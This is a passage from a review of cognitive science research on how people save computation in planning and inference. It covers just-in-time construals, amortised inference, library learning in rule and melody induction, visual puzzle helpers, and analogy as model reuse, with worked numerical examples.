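The planner could avoid this calculation by not choosing a construal in advance. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people begin with almost nothing in mind and add objects as they need them. In the maze with two routes, the planner imagines taking the short route as though nothing were in the way. At each step she looks at the next location. After four steps she sees A, adds it to her construal, and makes a new plan that avoids it. She arrives at the best construal without comparing the four possibilities or considering B. In the full model, she may also forget objects that she has not needed for a while.

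Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data with this model. It predicted people's memory of locations about as well as the value-guided model did, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 between prediction and response. It was much better at predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the value-guided model. This is expected, because people can't judge the value of an obstacle they haven't found yet.

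A further experiment separated the two models more sharply. People saw a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. Some obstacles were certain to touch the ball but didn't affect which bucket it landed in, while others touched it only about half the time but changed the bucket. People remembered the obstacles that were certain to touch the ball better than the ones that changed the bucket. The value-guided model, in which people keep only what affects the outcome, predicts the opposite. Its predictions correlated with memory at −0.65, compared with 0.84 for the just-in-time model.

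This result revives, in a new form, an explanation that Ho and colleagues had argued against, namely that people may remember an obstacle because their imagined path ran into it. The result does not show that people's construals are bad. In simulations on 40 random mazes, the just-in-time model gave the best balance of path length, computation and memory under most weightings of the three. Planning with every object included was better when computation was weighted heavily and memory lightly, presumably because replanning at each obstacle takes computation.

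The method works because only nearby objects matter in these tasks and the whole scene stays in view, so the planner can find what is relevant by looking along her path. The frame problem remains for anything the commuter has to recall from memory, such as the football match, which she cannot find out about by imagining her walk to the station. Chen and colleagues suggest that in familiar places people also draw on experience, such as by recalling landmarks that were useful on earlier trips. People might learn to predict the value of a construal from its features, as they seem to do with strategies, but Chen and colleagues doubt that such predictions carry over easily to new tasks.

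Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) address the problem of recall in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. In their system, a language model reads a description of a situation, proposes which background facts matter, and writes a small program that relates them. The system then calculates probabilities from that program alone. They tested it on stories about sports, some of which included unexpected facts contributed by other people. The system's answers were closer to human judgements than those of a language model working without the program. This shows that a small model built for a particular situation can handle facts that nobody planned for. But the language model that finds the relevant facts learned to do so from far more text than a person could read, so the system does not explain how people find them with little computation.

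Sometimes a person also has to decide whether to give up on the model she has. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, proposes that looking for a new representation is worthwhile when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C_{\text{discover}} + C_{\text{new}}\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[C_{\text{old}}\big]$$

$C_{\text{discover}}$ is the cost of finding the new representation, $C_{\text{new}}$ is the cost of solving the problem with it, and $C_{\text{old}}$ is the cost of continuing as before. If a mathematician expects to need another 60 hours with her present method, she should spend up to 50 hours looking for one that would solve the problem in 10. She can't know these numbers beforehand, but tedium and frustration may be signs that she is making little progress for her effort. Aenugu gives the example of John Napier, who complained of the tedium of long multiplications and divisions in the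 1614 work that presented his logarithms. Logarithms replace these operations with addition and subtraction.

Aenugu deliberately leaves open where new representations come from. Under the inequality, searching for one is worthwhile only if $C_{\text{discover}}$ is low enough. People who have already solved a problem with the same structure could keep it low by using that problem as a guide to what to include and what to ignore.

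## How people reuse the results of earlier inferences

A person facing a new problem has sometimes already worked out part of the answer and only needs to remember it. Most people can't tell what a famous black-and-white photograph of a dalmatian shows when they first look at it. Once they have found the dog, they see it immediately on every later viewing. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, use this example to argue that the visual system reuses its earlier result instead of starting again each time.

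Inference means working out how probable something is from what one knows. Most standard algorithms for it are memoryless, meaning they treat every question separately, so answering the same question twice takes twice the computation. Amortised inference reuses the results of earlier inferences so that later, related ones take less computation. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a machine over the years it uses it. Exact repeats are rare. Even when someone looks at a single picture, her eye and head movements keep changing the image she receives. A useful method therefore has to apply old results to questions that are only partly the same.

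### Caching

In the simplest method, caching, a person stores the answer to one query and uses it as a step in answering a larger one. Suppose the commuter knows there is a 0.3 chance of a football match today. The train is full with probability 0.8 if there is a match and 0.2 if there isn't. She is late with probability 0.5 if the train is full and 0.1 if it isn't.

She first asks how likely the train is to be full:

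$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

This takes two multiplications and an addition. She then asks how likely she is to be late:

$$0.38 \times 0.5 + 0.62 \times 0.1 = 0.252$$

This takes four operations, including the subtraction that gives 0.62. If she had forgotten the 0.38, she would have to work it out again first.

| Query | Operations starting afresh | Operations using the stored 0.38 |
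|---|---|---|
| Will the train be full? | 3 | 3 |
| Will she be late? | 7 | 4 |
| Ten more queries like the second | 70 | 40 |

Reuse avoids more computation when the first query is harder. If ten causes, each either present or absent, could fill the train, she might have to add up 1,024 combinations to answer the first query, but each later query would still take only four operations.

The shortcut gives the right answer only if the match affects her lateness through the train alone. If fans also block the street outside her office, the 0.38 chance of a full train doesn't account for that delay. The 0.38 is also out of date on a day when she knows there is a match. The chance of a full train is then 0.8 and her chance of being late is 0.42, so 0.252 is much too low. Any mistake in the first answer also carries over to later ones. If she had wrongly put the chance of a full train at 0.5,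 she would have put her chance of being late at 0.3. Researchers can look for these carried-over errors as a sign of reuse.

### Gershman and Goodman's bribery task

Gershman and Goodman showed people a diagram of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 otherwise. Participants saw whether some of the officers had defected and guessed whether another would.

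In the smaller query, which the researchers labelled C, people saw what two officers, $X$ and $Y$, had done and guessed about their superior, $M$. In the larger query, E, they also saw what $M$'s fellow officer $Z$ had done, and guessed about the general, $L$. The answer to C can serve as a step in answering E:

$$P(L \mid X,Y,Z) = \sum_M P(L \mid M,Z)\, \frac{P(M \mid X,Y)\, P(Z \mid M)}{P(Z \mid X,Y)}$$

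The answer to C is $P(M \mid X,Y)$. Suppose that $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have all defected. The right answers are then 0.84 for C and 0.80 for E. Someone who answered 0.6 to C and reused that answer correctly would give 0.73 for E.

The first experiment had 146 participants, who each answered six queries. Everyone saw query E fifth. Half saw query C third, so they could reuse their answer to it for E, while the rest saw C last. Participants chose "defect" or "loyal" and rated their confidence, and the researchers converted each choice and rating into a probability. On average, these probabilities followed the correct ones closely, with a correlation of 0.92.

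The researchers then put each person's answer to C into the formula and compared the result with that person's answer to E. The correlation between the two was 0.28 among people who had seen C first. Among those who had seen it last, it was −0.11, which is not reliably different from zero. The formula's predictions were also closer to people's answers in the first group, though this difference was barely statistically significant.

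A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's answers to E. Gershman and Goodman simulated a reasoner who estimates each probability from random samples and stores the estimate, and found that even small random errors in the stored estimates could produce a strong correlation. But they note that unrelated noise in people's responses could easily hide such a correlation. The weak correlation could mean that many people reused their answers and responded noisily, or that only a few people reused them.

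In the second experiment, another 134 people saw the queries in the same two orders and answered as fast as they could. The researchers compared each person's time on E with their time on another query, D, which had the same structure but contained no smaller query that anyone had seen. Only people who had already answered C were reliably faster on E than on D, and the difference between the groups again barely reached significance.

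Neither experiment shows that reuse made people more accurate. The first measured how well an answer to E agreed with the person's own answer to C, which might have been wrong. The second included only the 103 people who gave the more probable answer to E.

### Reuse or priming

Perhaps C only primed certain answers. Someone who has just very confidently chosen "defect" might lean towards choosing it again, without using the earlier result in any calculation.

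The answers to query D are evidence against a general leaning of this kind. People in the first group saw C, then D, then E, so priming should have affected D at least as much as E. Yet their answers to C did not predict their answers to D. The reversed order helps to rule out stable habits. A person who is always confident would give similar answers to C and E in either order, but the answers were related only when C came first.

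These controls do not rule out a more specific kind of priming. C matches part of E exactly, so a person could recognise that part, remember her earlier answer, and repeat it or adjust it slightly. The formula's prediction for E rises with the answer to C, so reusing the answer in this way would also produce a positive correlation. Familiarity with that part of the diagram could also make her faster. Gershman and Goodman do not report directly testing whether the correlation was stronger for E than for D, although they do compare speed between the two.

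People may repeat an earlier answer for reasons that have little to do with inference. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) discusses experiments that ask people the same question twice, and suggests that some may copy their first answer to save time and effort or to appear consistent. Only copying to save effort is a form of reuse, though a crude one, because someone who wants to appear consistent would copy even if thinking again took no effort.

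A hierarchy in which officers tend to do the opposite of their superiors would distinguish these explanations. Someone who thinks $M$ probably defected should conclude that the general probably stayed loyal. If people use their answer to C as a step in answering E, a higher answer to C should go with a lower answer to E. If C primes an answer or people copy their answer to C, the two answers should still rise together.

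### Learning how to infer

A stored answer helps only with queries that include it as a part. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) describes a more general method, in which a programmer trains a neural network to turn observations directly into probabilities. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network can quickly handle observations it wasn't trained on.

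A network with limited capacity cannot be accurate for every problem, so it does best to be accurate for the common ones. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) uses this to explain why people reason better with believable probabilities. Cohen and colleagues asked people to interpret medical tests, and participants' answers were further from the correct ones when the numbers were implausible, such as a false-alarm rate of 80%.

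Dasgupta and colleagues tested the idea directly in 2020 by controlling which problems people practised on. Each problem required people to combine a piece of evidence with a base rate, which is how common something is to begin with. Some people practised on problems where the evidence was very informative and the base rate was not. They learned to mostly ignore base rates, and then made errors on problems where the base rate mattered a lot. People who practised on the opposite kind of problem made the opposite errors, giving too little weight to the evidence. The two groups answered the same test problems differently, so they could not all have been using one fixed method.

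As an invented example, suppose the evidence is always nine times as likely under a hypothesis as under its alternative, and base rates during practice stay between 0.4 and 0.6. The right answer is then between 0.86 and 0.93, so someone who answers 0.9 every time avoids the calculation and is never wrong by more than 0.05. If she then gets a problem with a base rate of 0.1, the right answer is 0.5, but she still answers 0.9 out of habit.

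People may also carry over results from unrelated problems. In experiments that Dasgupta and colleagues published in 2018, people's inferences depended on the problems they had just solved, even though the problems were independent. Gershman suggests that this may be related to opinion surveys, where answers often depend on the order of the questions. He also cites another explanation of some of these order effects, which uses the mathematics of quantum probability. In these models, answering a question changes a person's state of mind, so order can matter even if the person stores no result for later.

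### When reuse is worth its price

Reusing a result saves computation but biases the new answer towards the old one. It is worthwhile when

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss from reuse}] < C_{\text{fresh}} - C_{\text{retrieve}}$$

The left side is how much worse the decision will be, on average, if the person reuses the stored result instead of making a fresh inference. $C_{\text{fresh}}$ is the time or effort a fresh inference takes, and $C_{\text{retrieve}}$ is the time or effort finding the stored result takes. Suppose the commuter can look up the football fixtures in one minute, remembers her usual plan instantly, and loses ten minutes by following it when there is a match. If one morning in 20 has a match, reusing the plan wastes half a minute per morning on average, which is less than the lookup takes, so she shouldn't look up the fixtures. If the chance of a match is 0.3, as in the earlier example,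 reusing the plan wastes three minutes on average, so she should look them up.

The commuter could also use the old result as a starting point. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* describes a model in which inference starts from a belief that earlier inferences reached under similar conditions and revises it step by step. Suppose each step of thinking halves the distance to the right answer, and the chance of a full train on a match day is 0.8. Starting from her stored 0.38, the commuter reaches 0.695 after two steps, while someone with no stored answer who starts from 0.5 reaches 0.725. On a day when she knows nothing about a match, 0.38 is already right and she needs no steps. The bias from reusing the old result is therefore largest when conditions have changed and she has little time to think.

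In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) measured how often people keep using an old solution after a better one becomes available. In each of their experiments, 100 people learned to reach objects in a grid maze and then had to reach a different object. In the first experiment, people often followed part of a route they already knew, even when it was longer than necessary. They also started moving sooner when they did so, which suggests they were planning less.

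In the second experiment, a new shortcut reduced the best route from 61 steps to 55. People still followed part of the old route 63% of the time. A standard planning program, which searches afresh each time, did so 39% of the time, and a program that always finds the shortest route never did. Carvalho and colleagues explain people's behaviour with a model in which people imagine going to other nearby objects while learning, and store what they work out. Their model kept to the old route 99.5% of the time, so people seem to have planned afresh more often than it predicts.

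Keeping to the old route may not have been efficient. In the researchers' example of people's timing, the move where most of the planning seems to happen takes one second, and other moves take a quarter of a second each. At that speed, the six extra steps take 1.5 seconds, which is longer than the one-second pause. People might still have saved mental effort, or they might not have noticed the shortcut, since finding it takes some planning.

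In the third experiment, people started slightly faster on a 56-step route from a place they had passed through before than on a 44-step route from an unfamiliar place. Having stored the longer route would explain this, but they might also have needed more time to orient themselves in the unfamiliar place.

A learner can avoid some of these errors by reusing stored results until they stop working, then making a new inference. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) describes a model that infers which hidden situation it is in and stores that conclusion with what it observed. When it encounters a similar observation, it retrieves the conclusion instead of repeating the inference, but it returns to full inference if its predictions become too inaccurate. This avoided 96.2% of full inferences, and the model still learned better from examples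 grouped by situation than from mixed ones, as people do. However, a learner who relies on inaccurate predictions to trigger a new inference has to make some bad predictions first.

Some signs can show in advance that reusing an earlier result may not work. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* suggests that slower inference is most useful when a situation is new, the image is unclear, or accuracy is especially important. People seem to consider, to some extent, whether reuse will help. In *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, adults and children aged five to ten reused their earlier questions, and did so most when those questions would be most informative.

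### Memory as a computational resource

Although people's memory is limited, Dasgupta and Gershman (2021), in *Memory as a Computational Resource*, also treat it as a way to save computation. Computer scientists have long known that a program that never stores its results may repeat the same work many times. Dasgupta and Gershman review evidence that people avoid such repetition by reusing earlier results in mental arithmetic, mental imagery, planning and probabilistic inference.

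Young children add two numbers by counting, and the time they take is proportional to the smaller number. By the age of ten, they can answer some sums from memory, and their answering time depends much less on the size of the numbers. Similarly, people at first take longer to recognise an object the further it is tilted from its usual orientation, as though they were turning it in their heads, but the delay shrinks with practice. Gershman uses the phrase "learning to think" to describe how the child learning sums works out the answers herself and remembers them, rather than observing new facts about the world.

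*How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (Daniel et al., 2015) discusses a study by Huys and colleagues in which people planned sequences of three to five moves. Most moves led to small gains or losses, but three lost 70 points and one gained 140. The researchers found signs that participants, who were not told how to plan, reused earlier results, and also ignored some possible sequences and split long ones into pieces.

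Because memory is limited too, people have to choose which results to keep. Gershman and Goodman expect stored results of larger inferences to save more computation per use but take up more memory, and people to favour results they will need often. Suppose the commuter has room for one number and expects ten queries that depend on the train, three of them about being late. Storing the 0.38 would save three operations on each of the ten queries, or 30 in all, while storing the 0.252 would save all seven operations on each of the three queries about being late, or 21. She should keep the 0.38 because, although it saves less each time, she can use it in more queries.

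A stored result is useful only if the person notices that it applies. This was easy in the bribery task because C was visibly part of E and came only two questions earlier. Gershman and Goodman leave open whether stored inferences interfere with one another, whether people reuse older ones less, and whether a reminder can bring them back.

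## How people build and reuse parts of earlier solutions

The commuter's stored 0.38 is no help in a city where she has never taken the train, but the method she used to work it out would apply there too. Methods can also share parts. For instance, someone who solves Rubik's cubes uses the same memorised sequence of moves in many solutions. To study how people acquire such parts, researchers often describe a solution as a small computer program, because a program can contain other programs.

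### Programs and libraries

Program induction means finding a short program that produces what one has observed. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 could memorise all four, or store "start at 2 and keep adding 2", which also lets her predict the next number. Finding such a program is difficult because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. In library learning, the learner saves useful pieces of the programs she finds, so that later programs are shorter and easier to find.

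A task from Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, shows how much one saved piece can help. A "magic egg" with stripes and spots touches a stick made of segments, and the length of the stick changes. The hidden rule is

$$\text{new length} = (\text{stripes} \times \text{old length}) - \text{spots}$$

In the researchers' model, a learner builds rules from seven items (the stripes, the spots, the old length and the numbers 0 to 3) and three operations (addition, subtraction and multiplication). The table shows how many rules she can write, first with these seven items and then with "stripes × old length" saved as an eighth.

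| Operations in the rule | Rules with seven items | Rules with eight items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 |
| One | 7 × 3 × 7 = 147 | 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 |
| Two | 2 × 7³ × 3² = 6,174 | 2 × 8³ × 3² = 9,216 |

(The 2 in the last row is there because the brackets can go around the first pair of items or the last. Rules that look different but always give the same answer count separately.)

The hidden rule has two operations, so a learner who tries shorter rules first may have to check as many as 6,328 candidates. If she first finds and saves "stripes × old length", she has to check at most 154 candidates to find that piece. The full rule then needs only one more operation, and she has to check at most 200 more candidates to find it. The two searches together cover no more than 354 candidates.

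Saving a useless piece makes the search longer. If she had saved "spots + 3" instead, the hidden rule would still need two operations, and she might have to check 9,416 candidates, about 50% more than with no library. A learner with limited time should therefore save only pieces she is likely to need again.

### Why the order of experience matters

These counts suggest that someone who sees easy examples first could find a rule she would otherwise miss. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley tested this in four experiments with 570 people in total. Participants saw three examples of eggs changing sticks, wrote down a guess at the rule, and predicted the outcome for eight new pairs of egg and stick. They then saw three more examples, with the first three still on the screen, and guessed and predicted again.

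For one group, the first three examples involved only stripes, so people could discover that stripes multiply the length before they had to think about spots. Another group saw the same two sets of examples in the opposite order. By the end, both groups had seen the same six examples, but they had learned different things:

| | Stripes first | Stripes and spots first |
|---|---|---|
| Final predictions that matched the hidden rule | 44.7% | 22.6% |
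| People who stated the hidden rule | 37.8% | 6% |

Random guessing would have matched the rule 5.9% of the time. A learner who weighed all six examples afresh would do equally well in either order. *Powering up causal generalization* (Zhao, Bramley and Lucas, 2022) had described a similar effect, in which people identified a compound rule only after seeing the examples in a helpful order.

People's written guesses suggest how this happened. Among those who saw stripes first and worked out that one feature multiplies the length, 79% went on to find the full rule. In the other group, 89% began with a complicated guess, such as that the stick shrinks if the egg has more stripes than spots and grows if it has more spots than stripes. Half of these people kept their guess or made it more elaborate after seeing the simpler examples.

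The unhelpful order may have done harm both by depriving people of a useful piece and by giving them a bad first guess to hold on to. They may have kept that guess partly to be consistent with what they had written down, as may happen when people answer the same question twice. The experiments did not include a group that saw all six examples at once. Such a group would have helped to separate the benefit of the good order from the harm of the bad one.

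Another version of the task gives more specific evidence that people reuse pieces. Participants again saw stripes first, but every egg in the second set had exactly one stripe. Two rules of the same length then fit all the examples:

$$(\text{stripes} \times \text{old length}) - \text{spots} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{stripes} \times (\text{old length} - \text{spots})$$

Someone who has stored "stripes × old length" can reach the first rule by adding one operation, but would have to take the stored expression apart to reach the second. In the first two experiments, 24.5% of people in this condition stated the first rule, and only one person stated the second.

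People may have multiplied before subtracting only because they learned that order at school. To test this, the researchers reversed the order of the two sets. People who first learned that spots shorten the stick should have stored "old length − spots" and arrived at the second rule, but only five of 126 arrived at it. The first rule also became less common, at 8.7% compared with 25.4% among people who saw the sets in the usual order. Most people stated neither rule clearly.

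The order of the examples affected what people found, but people did not simply build on whichever piece came first. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley suggest that people prefer to join pieces by adding or subtracting, and that some may have scrolled back and worked through the examples in a different order. Their best-fitting model mixes the predictions from both orders. It fits people's responses better than a model that goes through the examples once, but it has an extra parameter that lets it do so.

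### Limits on memory and on search

Rate-distortion theory leaves out the effort of finding a good representation, and it usually assumes that the learner's encoding stays fixed. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, add the effort of searching and a growing library of program pieces. Their model is a hierarchical adaptor grammar. An adaptor grammar is a set of rules for building programs in which a combination becomes more probable each time the learner uses it. This one is hierarchical because it has a local library, which holds pieces from the current sequence and starts empty for each new sequence, and a global library, which collects pieces from all the sequences so far.

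The limit on memory works through a penalty for long programs. A good program $\pi$ for a sequence $X$ has a low value of

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = d(X, \hat{X}) + \beta R(\pi)$$

Here $\hat{X}$ is the sequence the program produces, $d$ is the number of notes it gets wrong, $R(\pi)$ is the number of bits needed to write the program down using the libraries, and $\beta$ is the penalty per bit.

At each step, the learner considers only a few candidate programs and can go back to revise only a few of its earlier choices. The model draws both numbers at random, with averages $\lambda_s$ for search and $\lambda_b$ for backtracking. The learner may therefore miss the best program, even when it is short.

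Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the melody DEFB BBB. Suppose the learner has heard only the first four notes. One candidate is "climb four notes from D", or up(D, 4), which gives DEFG and gets the last note wrong. Another is to list all four notes. If the climb takes 5 bits and the list takes 11, their scores are $1 + 5\beta$ and $11\beta$, so the learner should accept the climb when $\beta$ is greater than 1/6.

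Three more Bs follow. A learner that cannot revise its first choice will add "repeat B three times" and remember the melody as DEFG BBB. A learner that can revise it will shorten the climb and lengthen the repetition. The result, `up(D, 3)` followed by `rep(B, 4)`, reproduces every note. If every number takes the same number of bits to write down, this version is also no longer than the one with the mistake.

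The candidates come from three places: the local library, the global library, and the basic grammar, which can build any program from scratch. The probability of proposing a particular piece is

$$p(\pi) \propto n_{\text{loc}}(\pi) + \alpha_{\text{loc}}\, n_{\text{glob}}(\pi) + \alpha_{\text{loc}}\,\alpha_{\text{glob}}\, H(\pi)$$

$n_{\text{loc}}$ and $n_{\text{glob}}$ are the number of times the learner has used the piece, as recorded in the local and global libraries. $H(\pi)$ is the probability of building the piece from scratch. $\alpha_{\text{loc}}$ controls how readily the learner looks beyond the current melody, and $\alpha_{\text{glob}}$ controls how readily the learner builds something new instead of using the global library.

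Suppose that both $\alpha$s are 1 and that two pieces each have a probability of 0.001 of being built from scratch. The learner has never used the first piece, and the second has a count of 2 in the local library and 3 in the global one. Their weights are 0.001 and 5.001, so the learner is about 5,000 times as likely to propose the familiar piece. The same probabilities determine how many bits a piece takes to write down, so the familiar piece is also about 12 bits shorter, and reusing it eases both limits.

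At the end of each melody, the model passes some of the local counts to the global library. It does not reanalyse earlier melodies when it discovers a better piece. Pieces it happens to find early are thus more likely to turn up again, and two learners who hear the same melodies in different orders can build different libraries.

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, this model balanced accuracy and length better than four simpler models, both on the melodies it learned from and on new ones. Its advantage over a model with a single library disappeared when the penalty per bit was very high. Allowing more search helped the models that had a library but made the model without one worse, because looking at more candidates gave it more chances to accept a needlessly complicated program.

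### Learning melodies

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 96 people. Each person learned five melodies made from six different notes. The researchers split every melody into six segments of about 15 notes, which is too many for most people to remember individually. Participants first copied a segment by pressing the key for each note as it appeared, then played it from memory. After five segments, they made up a continuation to fit the melody, without having heard the sixth.

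When playing from memory, people got 46% of the notes wrong, compared with 83% expected from random key presses and 64% for a model based only on which notes tend to follow which. The most common kind of mistake replaced part of the melody with something that a shorter program could produce. These mistakes had a frequency of 0.29, compared with 0.06 for repeats of earlier material, 0.05 for notes played too early or too late, and less than 0.01 for stretches played too high or too low.

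This looks like compression, but simplifications include any wrong notes that are easier to describe than the right ones, so a slip in a complicated passage will often count as one by chance. The more specific evidence is that the hierarchical model predicted which notes people would play, including their mistakes, better than the other models did.

People's timing also fitted the model. They tended to play in quick runs of about five notes separated by pauses, and they slowed down where the model moved from one piece of program to the next. A model that stores only runs of a repeated note also predicted some of the slowing, but less strongly.

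People became faster and slightly more accurate with practice. Practice alone explained less than 15% of the variation in performance, and people recalled a segment less well if the hierarchical model needed more bits for it. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that people's libraries were growing. But the number of bits needed by the model without a library also predicted errors, and its estimated effect was larger, though less certain. Some segments may have been harder regardless of what people had learned before.

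The researchers also fitted each model to each person's recall:

| Model | What it can reuse | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical adaptor grammar | Pieces of program, within and across melodies | 53 |
| Adaptor grammar | Pieces of program, from a single library | 21 |
| Fixed grammar | Nothing | 17 |
| Run-length encoding | Runs of a repeated note | 3 |
| Chunking | Stretches of notes, copied exactly | 2 |

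So the hierarchical model was the best description of just over half of the participants. Hardly anyone seemed to be storing exact copies.

The continuations are a better test of generalisation, because the researchers had not fitted the models to them. Compared with the real melody, people got 78% of the notes wrong, which is close to guessing. Even so, the hierarchical model predicted each person's continuations better than any other model did, using the library it had inferred from that person's recall. It was less good at predicting who would do well, and its predicted error rates had a correlation of 0.23 with people's actual ones.

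The researchers assigned melodies at random and estimated each person's memory and search limits from their playing, so the experiment does not show that changing the order of the melodies, or the resources people have, would change what they learn. Zhou and colleagues propose varying both directly in future studies.

### Building patterns from saved pieces

In the melody experiment, the researchers had to infer what was in people's libraries. In *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026) could see the libraries directly because participants chose which pieces to save. Participants copied patterns on a ten-by-ten grid. They started with five simple shapes, such as a line or a triangle, and combined them with operations such as adding one shape to another or reflecting it. They could press a button to save any intermediate result as a "helper"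 and use it in later puzzles.

A person can make a thick cross by first adding a horizontal line to its own reflection, which gives a thick line. She then reflects the thick line along the diagonal and adds this reflection to the thick line. Written out in full, the program takes six operations because it has to build the thick line twice, but if she has already saved the thick line, making the cross takes only two.

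The analysis covered 30 people, who each tried the same 14 patterns in the same order. They solved 92.4% of the patterns, and all but two people saved at least one helper. The average was 15.7 helpers per person. The share of steps in people's solutions that used a helper rose from 21% on the first pattern to 87% on the last. People also became more selective, saving many intermediate pieces early on but mostly the finished pattern later.

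Zhao, Sansone and colleagues compared people with a computer program that searched possible solutions from shortest to longest. The program solved all 14 patterns when it could save each finished pattern in a library as a new building block. Without the library, it solved only the first six before reaching its computation limit.

The number of candidates the program examined with its library correlated strongly with how long people took on each pattern (0.82). The length of the solution in basic shapes did not predict solution time (the correlation was −0.20), although people failed more often on patterns with longer solutions. This suggests that most of the effort went into finding a solution and that carrying it out was fairly easy. A long solution can be easy to find if the right pieces are already in the library. Similarly, someone who had saved half of the magic egg rule could find the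 whole rule within 200 candidates.

The study was exploratory and had only one condition, in which everyone could save helpers. The evidence that the later puzzles would have been too hard without helpers therefore comes from the computer program, not from people. Because the patterns came in a fixed order, it is hard to separate the effects of practice from differences between the patterns. The later patterns also contained more shapes from earlier ones, so people may have used more helpers simply because they had more opportunities. For example, an X that people built for the fifth pattern was useful in four of the later ones.

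Saving a helper took one click, and the helper then stayed on the screen, so people did not have to remember it. The computer program saved only finished patterns, so it does not explain why people saved intermediate pieces before they knew whether they would need them. During free play at the end, with no pattern to copy, 17 of the 30 people kept saving new helpers.

### Reusing pieces under time pressure

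If libraries save computation, we might expect people to rely on them more when they have less time. In *Compositionality under time pressure*, Rubino, Hamidi and colleagues (2023) had 66 people look for hidden paths through 40 mazes. Each path was made up of eight pieces, and each piece was four moves, such as "left, left, up, up". Each maze used only two different pieces, arranged in a pattern such as ABABABAB. People learned about the pieces beforehand and lost a "life" for every wrong move. In half the mazes, they had only 20 seconds to reach the goal.

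Time pressure reduced accuracy from 74% to 69%. When people had to guess which piece came next, they preferred the one that would give the pattern more repeats and mirror images, and time pressure did not change how often they did this. However, the computational model had a parameter for the tendency to reuse parts of the path so far, and this parameter was higher under time pressure. The researchers therefore concluded that people rely more on reuse when time is short.

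A later analysis of the same 66 people does not support that conclusion. In *Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality*, Rubino, Dayan and Wu used a fuller model and found that people preferred simple patterns equally with and without time pressure, but used the four-move pieces less under time pressure. People who know a piece can predict the rest of it once it has begun, so they should make fewer mistakes in the middle of a piece than at the start of a new one. This advantage shrank under time pressure, especially after people had discovered both pieces in a maze. Zhou and colleagues cite this later work as showing that time pressure makes people reuse more of what they have learned, but its results for learned pieces show the opposite.

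Using a newly learned piece therefore seems to take time. The people who relied most on the pieces also responded more slowly. In the allergist task, by contrast, remembering digits while applying a rule did no detectable harm. Rubino, Dayan and Wu suggest that new pieces may help people cope with limited resources only after a lot of practice. Their participants spent about half an hour on the task, with no comparison group that had practised for longer.

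In a second experiment, 59 new people tried the mazes without any explanation of the pieces. As they went on, they became more accurate in the middle of pieces but did not reliably improve at guessing which piece came next, which suggests that they were learning the pieces themselves. The order of the mazes was random, and people who happened to start with simpler patterns made slightly more use of the pieces in the second half of the experiment. This shows that order mattered even though nobody had designed it to teach anything.

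In a third experiment, the paths contained no pieces, but people still preferred moves that made the path simpler. This preference was associated with faster responses when the chosen move was simple, and it had no detectable effect on accuracy. Saving time without making more mistakes is consistent with using limited resources well, though the researchers did not work out which habit would be best for these mazes.

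### Finding a useful piece in a large library

In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the chance that the learner tries a saved piece depends on how simple it is and how often the learner has used it, in the current melody or in earlier ones. The formula has no term for how well the piece fits the notes the learner is trying to explain, which the learner finds out only after trying it.

Reusing stored pieces works well while the library is small. Suppose the learner can consider ten candidates, each with a one-in-five chance of being the right piece. The chance that the right piece comes up at least once is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If the library grows until each candidate has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the right piece, this falls to $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or just under 10%. The learner could forget pieces it rarely uses, but an unusual problem may require one of them. Zhou and colleagues'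 model leaves out the effort of maintaining a library, and the model of Zhao, Lucas and Bramley has no mechanism for forgetting.

People in these experiments had few pieces to choose from. The maze task had six, the helpers in the pattern task were all in view, and in the egg task people had discovered the useful piece a few minutes earlier. Outside the laboratory, a person may have thousands of solved problems but time to try only a few. She would do better to start from the new problem and look for an old one with the same structure.

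## Analogy as a mapping from a solved problem to a new one

A child who knows how keys work can learn a lot from being told that a password is like a key, even though a login page looks nothing like a front door. She will expect other passwords to fail, however similar they look, and she will know to guard her own. Nagy, Shen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Analogy making as amortised model construction* to propose that people build models of new situations largely by adapting models that worked before. This lets people reuse the effort they put into the old problem, both in deciding what to include in the model and in planning with it. The proposal also defines precisely what it means for two problems to have "the same structure".

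### Counting the cost of building a model

An engineer who designs a robot vacuum cleaner decides what its model of the world will contain, such as walls, dirt and the charging dock. The robot then only has to plan with that model. A person has to do both jobs with one brain. Nagy and colleagues therefore put both costs under a single limit, in what they call the on-demand objective:

$$\mathcal{M}^{*} = \arg\max_{\mathcal{M}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid \pi_{\mathcal{M}}, W\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_s(\mathcal{M}) + C_c(\mathcal{M}, W) \le C_{\max}$$

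$\mathcal{M}$ is the construal, $\pi_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the best plan according to it, and $R$ is the reward from following that plan in the real world, $W$. $C_s$ is the computation needed to solve the construal, $C_c$ is the computation needed to build it, and $C_{\max}$ is the most computation the person can do. Ho and colleagues don't include $C_c$ in their value of a construal.

Suppose the child has five minutes to work out how to read her email. The numbers here are invented.

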